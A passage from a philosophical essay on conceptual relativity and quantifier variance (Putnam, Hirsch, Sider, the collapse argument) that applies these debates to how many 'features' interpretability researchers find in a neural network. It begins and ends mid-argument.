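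The comparison with the Golden Mountain is unfair to the later Putnam. Someone who postulates a golden mountain has to expect a mountain's worth of gold that doesn't exist, but someone who speaks of $a+b$ doesn't have to expect anything new, because $a+b$ has the combined weight of $a$ and $b$ and is where they are. On the modest version of the thesis, the convention affects only whether we use a noun for the two of them.

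The charge of unintelligibility is more serious when we ask what "object" means in the two counts. If it means the same in both, "there are exactly three objects" and "there are exactly seven objects" contradict each other, so one is false. If it means different things, the counts don't conflict. Two people who report the same temperature as 20 degrees and 68 degrees also seem to disagree only because they left out the scale, and nobody draws philosophical conclusions from that.

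Putnam rejects both options. He says that Carnap and the Polish logician use "object" differently, although its meaning stays the same. Marvan reports that Putnam's favourite comparison is the sentence "There is too much coffee on the table", which can describe full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. No dictionary would list a separate meaning of "coffee" for each.

The comparison makes it believable that a word can behave this way, but it doesn't show that the difference between a use and a meaning matters for counting. Whether we speak of uses or meanings, "three" and "seven" each need an explanation of how the speaker is using "object", and both are true once we have it. Putnam's thesis then risks being unsurprising, because everybody already agrees that a word with two meanings can produce two counts. Matti Eklund's *Putnam on Ontology* discusses the version of the thesis in *Ethics without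 Ontology*. Eklund finds important elements of truth in what Putnam says, but his points are largely negative.

### Languages and theories

Raatikainen thinks Putnam has confused languages with theories. On Raatikainen's reconstruction, Carnap's language has a word for "red" and a word for "black", and the Polish logician's language adds a word for "is part of". But adding a word doesn't add any objects. Someone can use "is part of" and still believe in just three things, each of which is a part of itself and of nothing else. Adding a plus sign doesn't add objects either, since "$a+b$" might turn out to be another name for $a$. To get seven objects, one must assert that any two things have a sum, together with the usual axioms about parts. Professor Antipode can deny this in the same vocabulary. Raatikainen concludes that the two sides disagree because they have different beliefs, not because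 they have chosen different languages.

Raatikainen considers a reply that draws on Quine, who doubted any sharp line between a language and a theory. He answers that the line is sharp for formal languages like those in Putnam's example. A formal language fixes which sentences there are and what they mean, while a theory consists of the sentences asserted as true.

Putnam can concede much of this, because Marvan's account of translation already applies to theories. One theory is interpretable in another if we can define its terms in the other's language so that all its theorems become theorems of the other. We then translate the axiom about sums along with everything else, and the translations in the table don't depend on calling the two sides languages.

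Putnam can't concede that accepting the axiom is like accepting any other belief. Carnap's notion of a framework is useful here because a framework includes rules for accepting and rejecting statements as well as a vocabulary. In the framework of numbers, "there are numbers" follows from those rules. One could treat the axiom about sums as such a rule. However, it is not settled that Carnap understood frameworks this way. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, reports that Eklund takes a framework to be simply a natural language such as English. In a reply to Broughton, Eklund defends a sharpened version of his account of Carnap's distinction.

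Putnam could instead say that Antipode and the Polish logician mean different things by "there is". In a later reply to critics, which Raatikainen quotes, Putnam describes each language as already having its own ontology, so that choosing a language includes choosing what "there is" covers. Raatikainen's objection then becomes the question of whether "there is" can have several equally good meanings, as Hirsch's quantifier variance holds.

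### Optional languages

Donald Davidson raised a different difficulty, which was Putnam's original target in "Truth and Convention". Davidson held that if I understand a foreign sentence, I must be able to state its truth conditions in my own language in a way that a good translator would accept. No ordinary translator would render "there is an object that is partly red and partly black" as "there is a red object and there is a black object". So if Carnap's language is my own, the Polish logician's sentence is meaningless to me. I could adopt the Polish logician's language instead, but I could not regard both choices as open.

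Putnam rejects the assumption that each of us has only one language. He later adopted Jennifer Case's notion of an optional language, a smaller language within a natural language like English that speakers use for a particular purpose and then set aside. A natural language can contain any number of these. English speakers can count mereological sums as objects when doing mereology and leave them out when laying the table. They understand both ways of counting because they can explain both in English.

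A drawback of Case's idea is that talk of sums and talk of individuals no longer have equal status. As Marvan describes it, an optional language extends a more basic one, and here talk of sums extends talk of individuals. We need a special convention to bring in sums, but Marvan can't think of any convention by which we bring in ordinary objects.

He adds the philosopher Barry Smith's objection that the sum of a nose and the Eiffel Tower does not appear in any scientific law, while ordinary objects do. Together with Antipode's shorter list, this objection makes the three-object world a rather weak example of two descriptions where neither is better.

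### Whether the facts are the same

Marvan thinks physics has better examples. Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as neutrons and quarks, and bosons, such as photons. Any number of bosons can share a quantum state, but no two fermions can. Yet for certain systems, in a specified number of space and time dimensions, mathematical techniques can turn a model made only of fermions into an equivalent model made only of bosons, and back. Both models account for the same observations. Neither is an optional extension of the other, and both kinds of particle appear in scientific laws. Putnam concluded that for such systems the difference between bosons and fermions comes from the representation, not from what it represents.

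Unlike the three-object world, this example has no single word that two speakers use in conflicting ways, because "boson" and "fermion" have different meanings in physical theory. Marvan still accepts it as a second type of conceptual relativity.

It also raises the question, for both types, of how we know that the two descriptions are about the same facts. Translation alone can't establish this, because it concerns only the form of the two theories. Putnam noted that a theory of genetics and a theory of numbers might be interpretable in each other and still be about different things. We also can't state the common facts in a third, neutral description, since that description would then be the right one and the relativity would disappear.

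Marvan suggests that in the case of the three objects, we simply grasp that both speakers are describing the same small world. We can grasp this because Putnam described that world before he introduced the Polish logician, and we know that nobody has added anything to it since. We have no such starting point with bosons and fermions, and Marvan admits that he does not know how we can tell that both descriptions are of the same reality. Putnam thought we just know that nothing in physical reality changes when we switch descriptions.

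### What a case of conceptual relativity needs

We can draw four conditions for a genuine case of conceptual relativity from Putnam's examples and the objections to them. Dictionaries of different sizes would have to meet all four to qualify.

1. Both descriptions are about the same facts, and there is some reason to think so other than the existence of a translation. Theories of genetics and of numbers would fail here even if each were interpretable in the other.
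2. There is a rule that turns every statement of each description into a statement of the other that is true in the same circumstances. It has to work in both directions and for all the statements, not just for those that both sides find interesting. Talk of furniture and talk of particles fail this condition.
3. Taken at face value, the descriptions conflict over which things there are or how many. "There are three objects" and "Il y a trois objets" translate perfectly, but they make no case for relativity because they don't even seem to disagree.
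4. Neither description is better as an account of the facts. One may still be handier for some purpose, as Carnap and Putnam both allowed. But if one of them leaves out something real, or adds things that do no work, then we have a reason to prefer the other and to accept its count.

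## Quantifier variance: whether "there is" has one meaning

Carnap's count of three objects and the Polish logician's count of seven can both be correct if the two men mean different things by "there is". Putnam stopped short of saying that they do, but Eli Hirsch says so. Hirsch named the view quantifier variance in papers from the early 2000s on, and he credits Putnam with the basic idea.

### What "there is" does

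A quantifier is an expression that says how many things of some kind there are without naming any of them. "Everything" is one. Another is "there is", which logicians call the existential quantifier and write as $\exists$. "There is a table" becomes $\exists x\,\mathrm{Table}(x)$, which reads "there is an $x$ such that $x$ is a table". We can also count with it. "There are exactly two tables" means that there is an $x$ and there is a $y$, both are tables, $x$ is not $y$, and there is no further table:

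$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(\mathrm{Table}(x) \land \mathrm{Table}(y) \land x \neq y \land \neg\exists z\,(\mathrm{Table}(z) \land z \neq x \land z \neq y)\big)$$

So if "there is" changes its meaning, the answer to "how many?" can change with it.

Two rules govern how we reason with "there is":

- **Introduction.** From "$a$ is F", infer "there is an F".
- **Elimination.** Suppose a conclusion doesn't mention $a$, and it follows from "$a$ is F" with no other assumptions about $a$. Then it also follows from "there is an F".

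For example, "there is something red" follows from "$a$ is a red table" and doesn't mention $a$, so it also follows from "there is a red table". Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, hold that an expression is an existential quantifier if speakers use it according to these rules, or rules close to them. But the rules don't settle what there is. People who believe in tables and people who don't both infer "there is a table" from "$a$ is a table", but the second group never accepts a sentence of the form "$a$ is a table".

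### Several meanings and one world

In *Quantifier variance and realism* (2002), Hirsch asks his readers to clench a hand and consider whether a new object, a fist, has come into existence. He expects them to feel that there can't be anything deep to find out. They can see all the facts, and the only question is how their language describes them.

Hirsch and Warren split quantifier variance into a modest and a strong thesis. The modest thesis is that there are many possible languages in which the words for "there is" follow the usual rules, but sentences that sound the same differ in truth. "There are tables" might be true in one and false in another. The strong thesis adds that two such languages describe reality equally well if they are equivalent, though one may be more convenient. Two languages are equivalent if, for every sentence of one, the other has a sentence that is true in exactly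 the same possible circumstances.

The modest thesis would be trivial if it meant only that people could have used the words "there is" to mean something else, such as "I like". Hirsch and Warren therefore insist on the rules, claiming that the meaning of "there is" can change while the expression still works as a quantifier.

Hirsch is a realist about the things themselves. In "Ontology and Alternative Languages", an essay in *Metametaphysics* (Chalmers, Manley and Wasserman, 2009), he writes that our choice of language settles what we mean by "what exists" but not what exists. Hirsch and Warren compare this with the word "planet", since people invented the concept of a planet but not the planets. If we called tails "legs", the sentence "dogs have five legs" would become true, but dogs' bodies would stay the same. Hirsch thinks that changing the meaning of "there is" can likewise make a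 sentence true without changing what exists.

### When a dispute is merely verbal

Hirsch's *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005) describes an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Hirsch imagines a community that talks as she does. On the most plausible interpretation of their language, "cup" covers every vessel made for drinking, so "a glass is a cup" is true in that language. The only remaining dispute is whether ordinary English uses "cup" this way, which it does not.

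Hirsch turns this into a test. A dispute is merely verbal if each side can plausibly interpret the other as speaking a language in which the other's sentences are true. The interpretation has to be plausible because every dispute would pass if any interpretation were allowed. To judge plausibility, Hirsch relies on the principle of charity, a common idea in the philosophy of language that, other things being equal, we should interpret a community so that most of what its members say is true or at least reasonable. He gives extra weight to what people say about things in plain view and to simple statements that they should know to be true just from understanding the words.

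He also gives weight to which claims people would withdraw. A friend of his claimed that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. We could try to find a meaning of "faster" that makes this true, but the friend would withdraw the claim after a few experiments, and on the new meaning he would be wrong to do so. So the friend is mistaken about how balls move. Someone who says that eighteen rows of seven coins make 146 coins would likewise withdraw the claim after counting them, so that dispute isn't verbal either.

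Most disputes fail the test for a simpler reason, which is that we have no idea how to interpret both sides as right. Hirsch's examples include whether God exists, whether there is life on other planets, and whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, that is, whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. An interpretation that made the conjecture false would also have to make "the number of stars is even, greater than two, and not the sum of two primes" true in some circumstances and false in others, and we can't say in which circumstances it would be true.

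### Whether a table's parts make up anything

Philosophers have argued about whether the parts of a table make up a further thing, the table. Mereological nihilists say they don't. Sider's *Ontological realism* describes nihilists as holding that only simples, things without parts, exist, and that where we speak of a table there are just simples "arranged table-wise". Universalists agree with the Polish logician that any things whatever have a sum, so they accept the table and also the sum of the table and the Eiffel Tower. Most people accept the table but not that sum.

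Suppose a table consists of a top and four legs, and that these have no parts. The nihilist then counts five things, the universalist counts 31, and most English speakers would probably say six. All three agree about where the wood is, what it weighs and what will happen if someone leans on it.

Hirsch works out his test in detail on two other theories of objects, but the same steps apply here. Take first a universalist interpreting a community of nihilists. If the nihilists mean what the universalist means by "there is", they are denying the existence of something in front of their eyes, and no further evidence would change their minds. It is more charitable to suppose that their "there is" covers only things without parts. "There is no table" would then mean that nothing without parts is a table, which is true. The restriction would be like the one in "there's no beer", which usually means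 that there is none in the fridge, except that it would belong to the nihilists' language and hold in every conversation.

The nihilist can't interpret the universalist in the same way, because saying that the universalist's "there is" covers more things would mean admitting that there are more things. The nihilist therefore has to interpret whole sentences, and can take "there is a table" to be true whenever some simples are arranged table-wise. More generally, a disputed sentence is true in the universalist's language if it follows from facts that both sides accept together with the principle that any things make up a further thing. The nihilist treats this principle as a rule of the universalist's language instead of a false belief.

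The dispute passes the test, so Hirsch concludes that the only question left is which language is English, and that ordinary usage answers it. English speakers say that there are tables and deny that any object is made up of a table and the Eiffel Tower. If the nihilist and the universalist claim to be speaking plain English, both are wrong.

This result assumes that both sides believe in simples. Hirsch credits Theodore Sider with pointing out that the question whether there are any simples may not be verbal. Hirsch also suggests the same about the dispute over whether abstract things such as numbers exist.

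The test may also be less charitable than it seems. *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* objects that ontologists think they are arguing about more than words, and that Hirsch's interpretation makes nonsense of how they see themselves. Nihilists do protest when told that they only mean "nothing without parts is a table". Hirsch has to say that we should trust what they say about tables more than what they say about their own dispute.

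### Where Hirsch and Putnam part

Hirsch notes that quantifier variance is central to many of Putnam's writings, but says he doesn't share their anti-realist slant. He was referring to works from 1987 and 1994, and his view is closer to Putnam's later views.

Putnam and Hirsch also disagree about meaning. Putnam thought there was no right answer about how the two speakers' sentences are related. Hirsch asks only whether the sentences are true in the same possible circumstances, so he can say that the nihilist and the universalist are describing the same facts. While Putnam left the choice of language open, Hirsch thinks "how many things are there?" already has an answer in English, which philosophers can get wrong.

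### The collapse argument

If both quantifiers obey the same rules, a short proof seems to show that they can't differ. It goes back to a result J. H. Harris published in 1982, and Bob Hale and Crispin Wright later used it against quantifier variance. The proof puts both quantifiers into one language, with $\exists_U$ for the universalist's "there is" and $\exists_N$ for the nihilist's.

1. Suppose that $\exists_U x\,\mathrm{Table}(x)$.
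2. Let $a$ be a temporary name for one of these tables, so that $\mathrm{Table}(a)$.
3. By the introduction rule for $\exists_N$, it follows that $\exists_N x\,\mathrm{Table}(x)$.
4. The sentence in step 3 doesn't mention $a$, so by the elimination rule for $\exists_U$ it follows from the sentence in step 1.

Swapping the two quantifiers gives a proof in the other direction. The same steps work for any predicate, so whatever exists in one sense also exists in the other. This contradicts the variantist's claim that there are tables in the universalist's sense but not in the nihilist's.

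Hirsch and Warren reply that the argument rests on a confusion between using a sentence and talking about it. The sentence in step 1 belongs to the universalist's language and the one in step 3 to the nihilist's. The nihilist's introduction rule covers names in the nihilist's own language, which has no name for a table. Nihilists can agree that "$a$ is a table" is true in the universalist's language, but they can't say in their own language that $a$ is a table. Hirsch and Warren compare a language just like English except that its speakers call sharks "dogs". "Dogs live in the water" is true in that language, but it doesn't follow that dogs live in the water.

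A critic can answer by building the combined language. Eklund discusses this option in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance* (2021). Warren thinks that combining the languages changes them, because once $\exists_N$ has to obey its rule for names borrowed from the universalist, it no longer means what it meant to the nihilist. The proof would then show nothing about the original two languages. Eklund grants that Warren may be right, but finds it natural to think that if there are two meanings, one language could have a word for each. The variantist needs to explain why these two can't be expressed in the same language.

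They could if the nihilist's introduction rule were weaker. Jason Turner, defending a different view, proposed that to infer "there is an F" we need both "$a$ is F" and "there is something identical to $a$". The nihilist denies the second when $a$ is a table, so the proof stops at step 2. But the weaker rule is not the usual one, and following the usual rules was supposed to show that both expressions are quantifiers.

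Eklund therefore distinguishes two versions of the view. The weak version says that there are languages in which each side's typical sentences are true. The strong version says that these languages have different unrestricted quantifiers. Hirsch's statements of his view require only the weak version. Hirsch and Warren say that anyone who demands more from a "real" quantifier can read them as talking about quantifier-like expressions. On that reading, the table dispute is still verbal, but "there is" may have only one meaning as a true quantifier.

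A similar dispute arises over an objection that Eklund and John Hawthorne developed. On the standard theory of truth, "$a$ is a table" is true if what "$a$" refers to is a table. Nihilists say that there is no such thing, so it is hard to see how they could call the universalist's sentence true. Hirsch and Warren found a way around this with set theory. Roughly, the nihilist can let "$a$" refer to something nihilists accept, such as a set of simples, and reinterpret "is a table" to match. Eklund answers that, on this interpretation, the universalist isn't talking about any more things than the nihilist already believes in.

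### A version without names

Cian Dorr rebuilt the collapse argument so that it doesn't need a combined language. Sider (2023) presents Dorr's version in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance* and offers variantists a reply to the argument, although he rejects Hirsch's view himself.

In Dorr's version we stay in our own language and talk about what other people's words mean. A predicate such as "is a table" expresses a concept, and a sentence expresses a proposition. The meaning of a quantifier is a function that turns a concept into a proposition, as "there is" turns the concept of a table into the proposition that there is a table. We also need a way to turn a proposition $p$ into a concept, which is the concept of being such that $p$ is true. Everything falls under this concept if $p$ is true and nothing does if $p$ is false. We can now state the two rules as conditions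 on a function $Q$:

- **Introduction.** Every concept $c$ entails the concept of being such that $Q(c)$ is true.
- **Elimination.** If $c$ entails the concept of being such that $p$ is true, then $Q(c)$ entails $p$.

Let $N$ and $U$ be the meanings of "there is" for the nihilist and the universalist, and let $t$ be the concept of a table. If $N$ meets the first condition, $t$ entails being such that $N(t)$ is true. If $U$ meets the second, $U(t)$ entails $N(t)$. The same steps with $N$ and $U$ exchanged show that $N(t)$ entails $U(t)$. The argument uses no names and involves no translation between languages.

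Sider's answer depends on what "entails" means. If it means that, necessarily, everything that falls under the first concept falls under the second, then the two sides would mean different things by "entails", because "everything" is a quantifier. Each function would then be sure to meet the conditions only in its own speakers' sense of the word, but Dorr's argument needs both functions to meet them in a single sense.

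If "entails" instead means the same in every language, Sider advises the variantist to deny that $N$ meets the first condition. Universalists say that there are tables, and they agree that the nihilist's sentence "there are tables" is false. So they say that there are tables which are not such that $N(t)$ is true, and therefore that $t$ doesn't entail being such that $N(t)$ is true. Since "entails" has the same meaning for the nihilist, the nihilist has to agree. The nihilist can also reach this conclusion in their own language, because there are simples arranged table-wise although $N(t)$ is false.

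$N$ still meets a weaker condition. If anything the nihilist recognizes falls under a concept, $N$ yields a truth for that concept. Sider argues that everyday reasoning requires only this condition, since we infer "there is an F" from sentences about particular things.

This answer seems to give one language a special status after all, because on Sider's account only the quantifier in the most inclusive language fully meets both conditions. Sider says this status is only logical. The most inclusive quantifier captures every distinction expressible in any of the languages, but it doesn't follow that it is the right one for asking what really exists. The answer also assumes that all the languages share one stock of concepts, rooted in the same underlying facts. Sider finds this plausible for disputes about parts and wholes but sees a tension when people introduce new objects by definition,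 as some philosophers do with numbers.

### Joint-carving

The other main objection accepts that "there is" could have had several meanings but holds that one of them may describe the world better than the rest. It builds on David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. For example, being an electron is more natural than being either an electron or a cow, because electrons resemble one another in mass and charge, while electrons and cows have nothing interesting in common.

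A language could lack words for electrons and cows but have "blick" for anything that is an electron or a cow and "dorn" for anything that is an electron or not a cow. Its speakers could still pick out electrons as the things that are both blick and dorn, and cows as the things that are blick but not dorn. They could state every fact that we can, yet their vocabulary seems a worse match for the way things are. Philosophers describe this difference by saying that "electron" carves nature at its joints and "blick" does not.

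Lewis thought that an unrestricted "exists" could have only one meaning, and he used this to argue for universalism. If things sometimes make up a further thing and sometimes don't, there will be borderline cases, such as a table that someone is gradually taking apart. It would then be vague how many things exist, which he thought impossible. Hirsch and Warren answer that "exists" can be vague in the same way as "bald" if our usage doesn't decide between several possible meanings.

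Sider accepts the modest thesis but applies the idea of joint-carving to "there is" itself. His view, ontological realism, is that one meaning of the quantifier matches the world's structure better than any other. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) he argues that our most successful theories all use quantifiers, and that this gives us the same kind of reason to think quantifiers match something real as we have for "electron". Ontologists could then ask their questions in Ontologese, his name for a language with this best quantifier, instead of English. Even if Hirsch's test showed that a dispute in English was merely verbal, the same people could have a real dispute in Ontologese. Sider thinks "there are chairs" is true in ordinary English but that, in the best sense of "there are", there are no things with parts.

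Hirsch and Warren don't see what it could mean for one of two equivalent languages to be closer to the truth when the sentences of both are literally true. They also pose a dilemma for anyone who adds a phrase like "in reality" to say what exists in the special sense. If sentences with the phrase have clear truth conditions, we can interpret each side charitably again, so that each speaks truly in its own language. If they don't, it is unclear what the dispute is about.

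The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Someone can introduce a word for whatever meaning best matches the world's structure, much as people used "gold" for a certain metal before they knew what it was made of. Two people who disagreed about what gold was made of weren't both right in their own languages, because the metal itself helped determine what they were talking about. But this works for "there is" only if one meaning matches best, which Hirsch denies.

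The blick example is harder for Hirsch to handle. Hirsch and Warren hold that any two equivalent languages are equally good, so to be consistent Hirsch has to call the language in that example only inconvenient. Someone who thinks its speakers are missing something has a reason to reject the principle. Showing that "there is" resembles "electron" in this respect would take a further argument. Electrons share a mass and charge, but it is less clear what we could point to in the case of the quantifier.

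Hirsch judges two descriptions equivalent if they are true in all the same possible circumstances. Hawthorne, in Chalmers and colleagues' volume, objects that all the truths of pure mathematics would then say the same thing, which makes it hard to explain what a mathematician learns. Hirsch and Warren accept that two sentences can meet this standard and still differ in meaning. A universalist who sees a brown dog next to a green turtle may say "there is something here that is partly brown and partly green", and Hirsch and Warren doubt that English has any sentence with exactly that meaning. They don't regard this as a major problem, because speakers of the two languages can still distinguish the same circumstances.

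### Two researchers with different counts

Suppose two researchers study the network from the coloured shapes example, and one reports six features and the other nine. Hirsch would first ask whether either would change their count after learning more. If one had miscounted, or had trained on too few pictures, the dispute would be about the network. But suppose they have the same activation vectors, know about each other's dictionaries and still disagree.

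Hirsch would then try to interpret each researcher as speaking truly. When the second says that the red triangle feature is on, the first can take this to mean that red and triangle are both on. When the first says that red is on, the second can take this to mean that one of the three red combinations is on. If everything either says about features can be reinterpreted this way, the dispute passes the test, and neither researcher is mistaken about the network. In disputes about tables, Hirsch settles which side speaks plain English, but he could not do so here because "feature" in this sense is a technical term. He also developed his test for objects that people can see, and features are not visible, though he and Warren suggest trying quantifier variance on the theoretical entities of science.

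Someone persuaded by the collapse argument would say that if both researchers are right, they must mean different things by "feature", not by "there is". If they mean the same thing by "feature" and the red triangle is one, then there is such a feature, whoever is counting, and the first researcher has left it out.

Sider could grant that each researcher speaks truly and still think one has the better description. He would ask whether the six features or the nine match the structure of the network, as "electron" matches the structure of matter and "blick" does not. Hirsch would reply that if the two descriptions are equivalent, there is nothing more about the network to find out, and the researchers should use whichever list is more convenient.

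## What "feature" must mean before features can be counted

Some researchers count six features in the coloured shapes network and others count nine. If they mean different things by "feature", their disagreement is more ordinary than the one between Carnap and the Polish logician, because people often count different things in the same place.

### One pack, fifty-two cards

Frege warned in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that if we could each understand whatever we liked by "one", sentences about the number one would have no common content. He also explained how a single thing can seem to have several numbers. If you hand someone a stone and ask what it weighs, they know what to find out, but if you hand them a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they don't, because you might want the number of cards, complete packs or points in the game skat. The *Iliad* is likewise one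 poem, 24 books or a great many lines.

He concluded that numbers don't belong to things the way colours do. When we state a number, we say how many things fall under a concept, so we need a noun before we can count. Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a noun that settles what counts as one thing of its kind. "Card" and "pack" are sortals, but "red thing" is not, because the parts of a red thing are usually red things too.

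The same person can say that there is one pack and that there are fifty-two cards without contradiction, and "there is" means the same thing in both claims. We choose whether to count packs or cards, but once we have chosen, the answer isn't up to us, so someone who counts fifty-one cards in a full pack has miscounted.

We can test whether a dispute about number is of this harmless kind by asking each side the other's question. The dispute between Carnap and the Polish logician fails this test. Asked how many sums of individuals there are, the Polish logician says seven, while Carnap denies that separate individuals have sums at all. Specifying the noun doesn't help, because they disagree about whether anything falls under it. Ambiguity in the word "object" can't explain the disagreement either, because logicians can write "there are at least four things" without a noun, using only "there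 is", "and" and "is not identical to".

The two researchers pass the test if we ask them about latents, since both agree that one dictionary has six latents and the other nine. They also agree that every direction in the space exists whether or not a dictionary uses it, including the one halfway between red and triangle. So the researcher who counts six features isn't denying that any direction exists, and the two disagree about which directions to call features.

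A defender of quantifier variance can reply that the choice of noun is itself in dispute. People who ask how many features a network has want to know how many parts the network itself uses, however researchers list them, and they disagree about which noun picks out those parts. Nobody thinks there is one correct noun for counting a pile of cards. If nothing about the network favours one noun either, there is no such thing as *the* number of its features, and Frege's diagnosis only moves the relativity from "there is" to "feature".

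This reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal. If the relativity lies in "feature", nobody has to defend several meanings of "there is" against the collapse argument. The sceptical conclusion also becomes weaker, because there are now several facts about the number of features rather than none. The question "how many features?" is then incomplete in the same way as "what is the number of this pile?".

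The variance theorist has a stronger case if a feature is a property of inputs. Suppose one researcher thinks any two properties make up a further one, so that being a red triangle is a property in addition to being red and being a triangle. Another thinks there are only the basic properties, which can occur together. Both already use the noun "property", so specifying it won't settle their dispute. This dispute does resemble the one over whether $a+b$ exists in addition to $a$ and $b$.

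### What researchers have called features

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from the philosophy of mind to the word "feature". A representation has a vehicle, the thing inside the system that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. In a neural network, a direction might be the vehicle and the Golden Gate Bridge the content, and researchers call both of them features.

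An earlier post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples of how researchers use the word "feature". In an influential 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote of features "connected by weights", which must be inside the network, but also of neurons that recognize "dog related features", which are outside it. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also described features as directions.

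Someone counting vehicles and someone counting contents can get different totals without disagreeing. The polysemantic neuron in Bricken and colleagues' language model was one vehicle with four contents. The two-valued attribute that Makelov and colleagues found spread over at least ten latents was one content with many vehicles. The superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons, makes most sense if "features" doesn't mean neurons or anything else the network has a fixed number of.

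Contents are also hard to count. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Until we know whether a latent stands for cats or for cat-shaped things, we can't say whether a second latent that fires on toy cats adds a new content. Williams and colleagues also report the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a network might represent whole facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as well as objects and properties. This could make the count much larger, since a network that could represent 1,000 cities and 200 countries might be able to represent 200,000 claims of the form "city X is the capital of country Y".

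In *Position* (2026), a paper on what kinds of evidence interpretability claims need, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list four things inside a network that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network responsible for some behaviour). They think the ambiguity comes from real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They based the list on their own reading of the literature, not a poll of researchers, so it doesn't show how common each usage is.

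For their purposes, Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through zero. Whether a feature means anything must then be tested separately by experiment. The definition is clear, but even a single plane contains infinitely many lines, so it gives no useful count until we add a condition about which subspaces matter.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds two conditions. A feature is a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret, and strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour associated with that concept. The first condition makes the count depend partly on us. If it covers only concepts people already have, the network gains features whenever we learn new concepts, and if it covers any concept people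 could learn, nobody knows how many features there are.

The second condition requires a feature to have a causal effect on what the network does. A commenter on Williams's post thought the difference between features found by their local statistics and features found by their effect on the whole computation was more confusing than the difference between vehicles and contents. Sparse autoencoders find latents by their statistics. Experiments have shown that some latents also affect behaviour, but the training loss doesn't require this.

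The number of features in the coloured shapes network depends on which of these meanings we choose:

| Meaning of "feature" | Number in the coloured shapes network |
|---|---|
| A single colour or shape | 6 |
| A combination of a colour and a shape | 9 |
| A latent | As many as the dictionary uses |
| A direction | Infinitely many |
| A subspace for one way in which pictures vary | 2 (colour and shape) |
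| A causal unit | Depends on the later layers |

On the causal meaning of "feature", the count depends on what the later layers do with the activation vectors, so the vectors alone don't determine it. Suppose the later layers only check whether a picture is a red triangle, by reading along the direction halfway between red and triangle and ignoring anything below a threshold. Replacing a blue square with a green circle then makes no difference to the output, and the network has one feature. If the later layers name the colour and the shape separately, it has more.

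Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting seems to be a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the real level. This supports the comparison with cards, except that we can calculate the number of cards from the number of packs, at fifty-two cards to a pack. No such rule connects the number of latents in a small dictionary with the number in a large one, because Bricken and colleagues' latents both split and merged from one dictionary to the next.

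### When the noun leaves the number open

Choosing a noun may not settle the number. Suppose a dictionary has four latents whose directions lie in one plane, at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees. We decide that a feature is what a group of latents with nearly the same direction stands for. We measure how close two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Here the cosine is 0.77 for neighbours, 0.17 for latents 80 degrees apart, and $-0.5$ for the first and last.

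Suppose four latents lie in a plane at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees, and we link any two whose cosine similarity is above 0.7. Each latent is then linked only to its neighbours. If we count all latents connected by a chain of links as one feature, there is one feature. If we instead require every pair within a group to be linked, we get two features by grouping 0 with 40 and 80 with 120, but three if we start by pairing 40 with 80, because neither of the other latents can join that pair. If we raise the threshold to 0.8, no latents are linked and there are four features.

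Researchers who want to say that several similar latents stand for one feature need a rule for when two latents stand for the same feature, like Bricken and colleagues' cut-off for linking latents. We haven't decided on such a rule, and "has nearly the same direction" isn't enough to settle the question. The problem isn't the meaning of "there is", since everyone agrees that there are four latents and agrees on the angles between them.

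This resembles the "problem of the many", which the philosopher Peter Unger raised in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equally good claim to be the cloud. It seems there must be either many clouds where we see one, or none at all. In 1993 David Lewis discussed the same puzzle about a cat with loose hairs. Leaving out different hairs gives many cat-shaped collections of matter, and calling only one of them the cat seems arbitrary.

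Lewis suggested two ways of keeping the number at one. First, the candidates overlap almost completely, and in everyday counting we treat things that are almost identical as one. Second, nobody has decided which candidate "cat" applies to, but there would be exactly one cat on the mat whichever we chose, so "There is one cat on the mat" is true even though we can't say which collection of matter it is.

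Both answers work for very small differences between directions. If we turn the direction of an Arabic script latent by a hundredth of a degree, the dictionary works almost as well as before. We needn't conclude that the network has infinitely many features for Arabic script, because these directions are almost identical and any reasonable way of choosing among them leaves one.

Neither answer works for the four latents. Each latent is fairly close to its neighbours, but the first and last point in very different directions, so closeness doesn't sort them into groups. The ways of deciding also give different numbers, so on Lewis's second approach we can say only what holds on all of them, that there are between one and four features.

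### Features that vary continuously

The examples so far have treated a feature as a direction or a group of directions, but some things that a network represents vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, sentences that differed mainly in the value of one quantity, such as a temperature, a date or a colour. They plotted the activation vectors and found curves and curved surfaces. The days of the week lay in a cycle, as Engels and colleagues had found earlier. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. The points in between therefore affect the network's behaviour, even though there are no days between Wednesday and Thursday.

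Such a cycle is a single feature in one natural sense, because only one thing varies along it, but it takes up two dimensions. To see how many latents it needs, take points spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary of $N$ evenly spaced directions, with only one latent active at a time. An input at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction is best rebuilt with strength $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is never more than $\pi/N$ in either direction, so the average error is

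$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi \;=\; \frac{1}{2}-\frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

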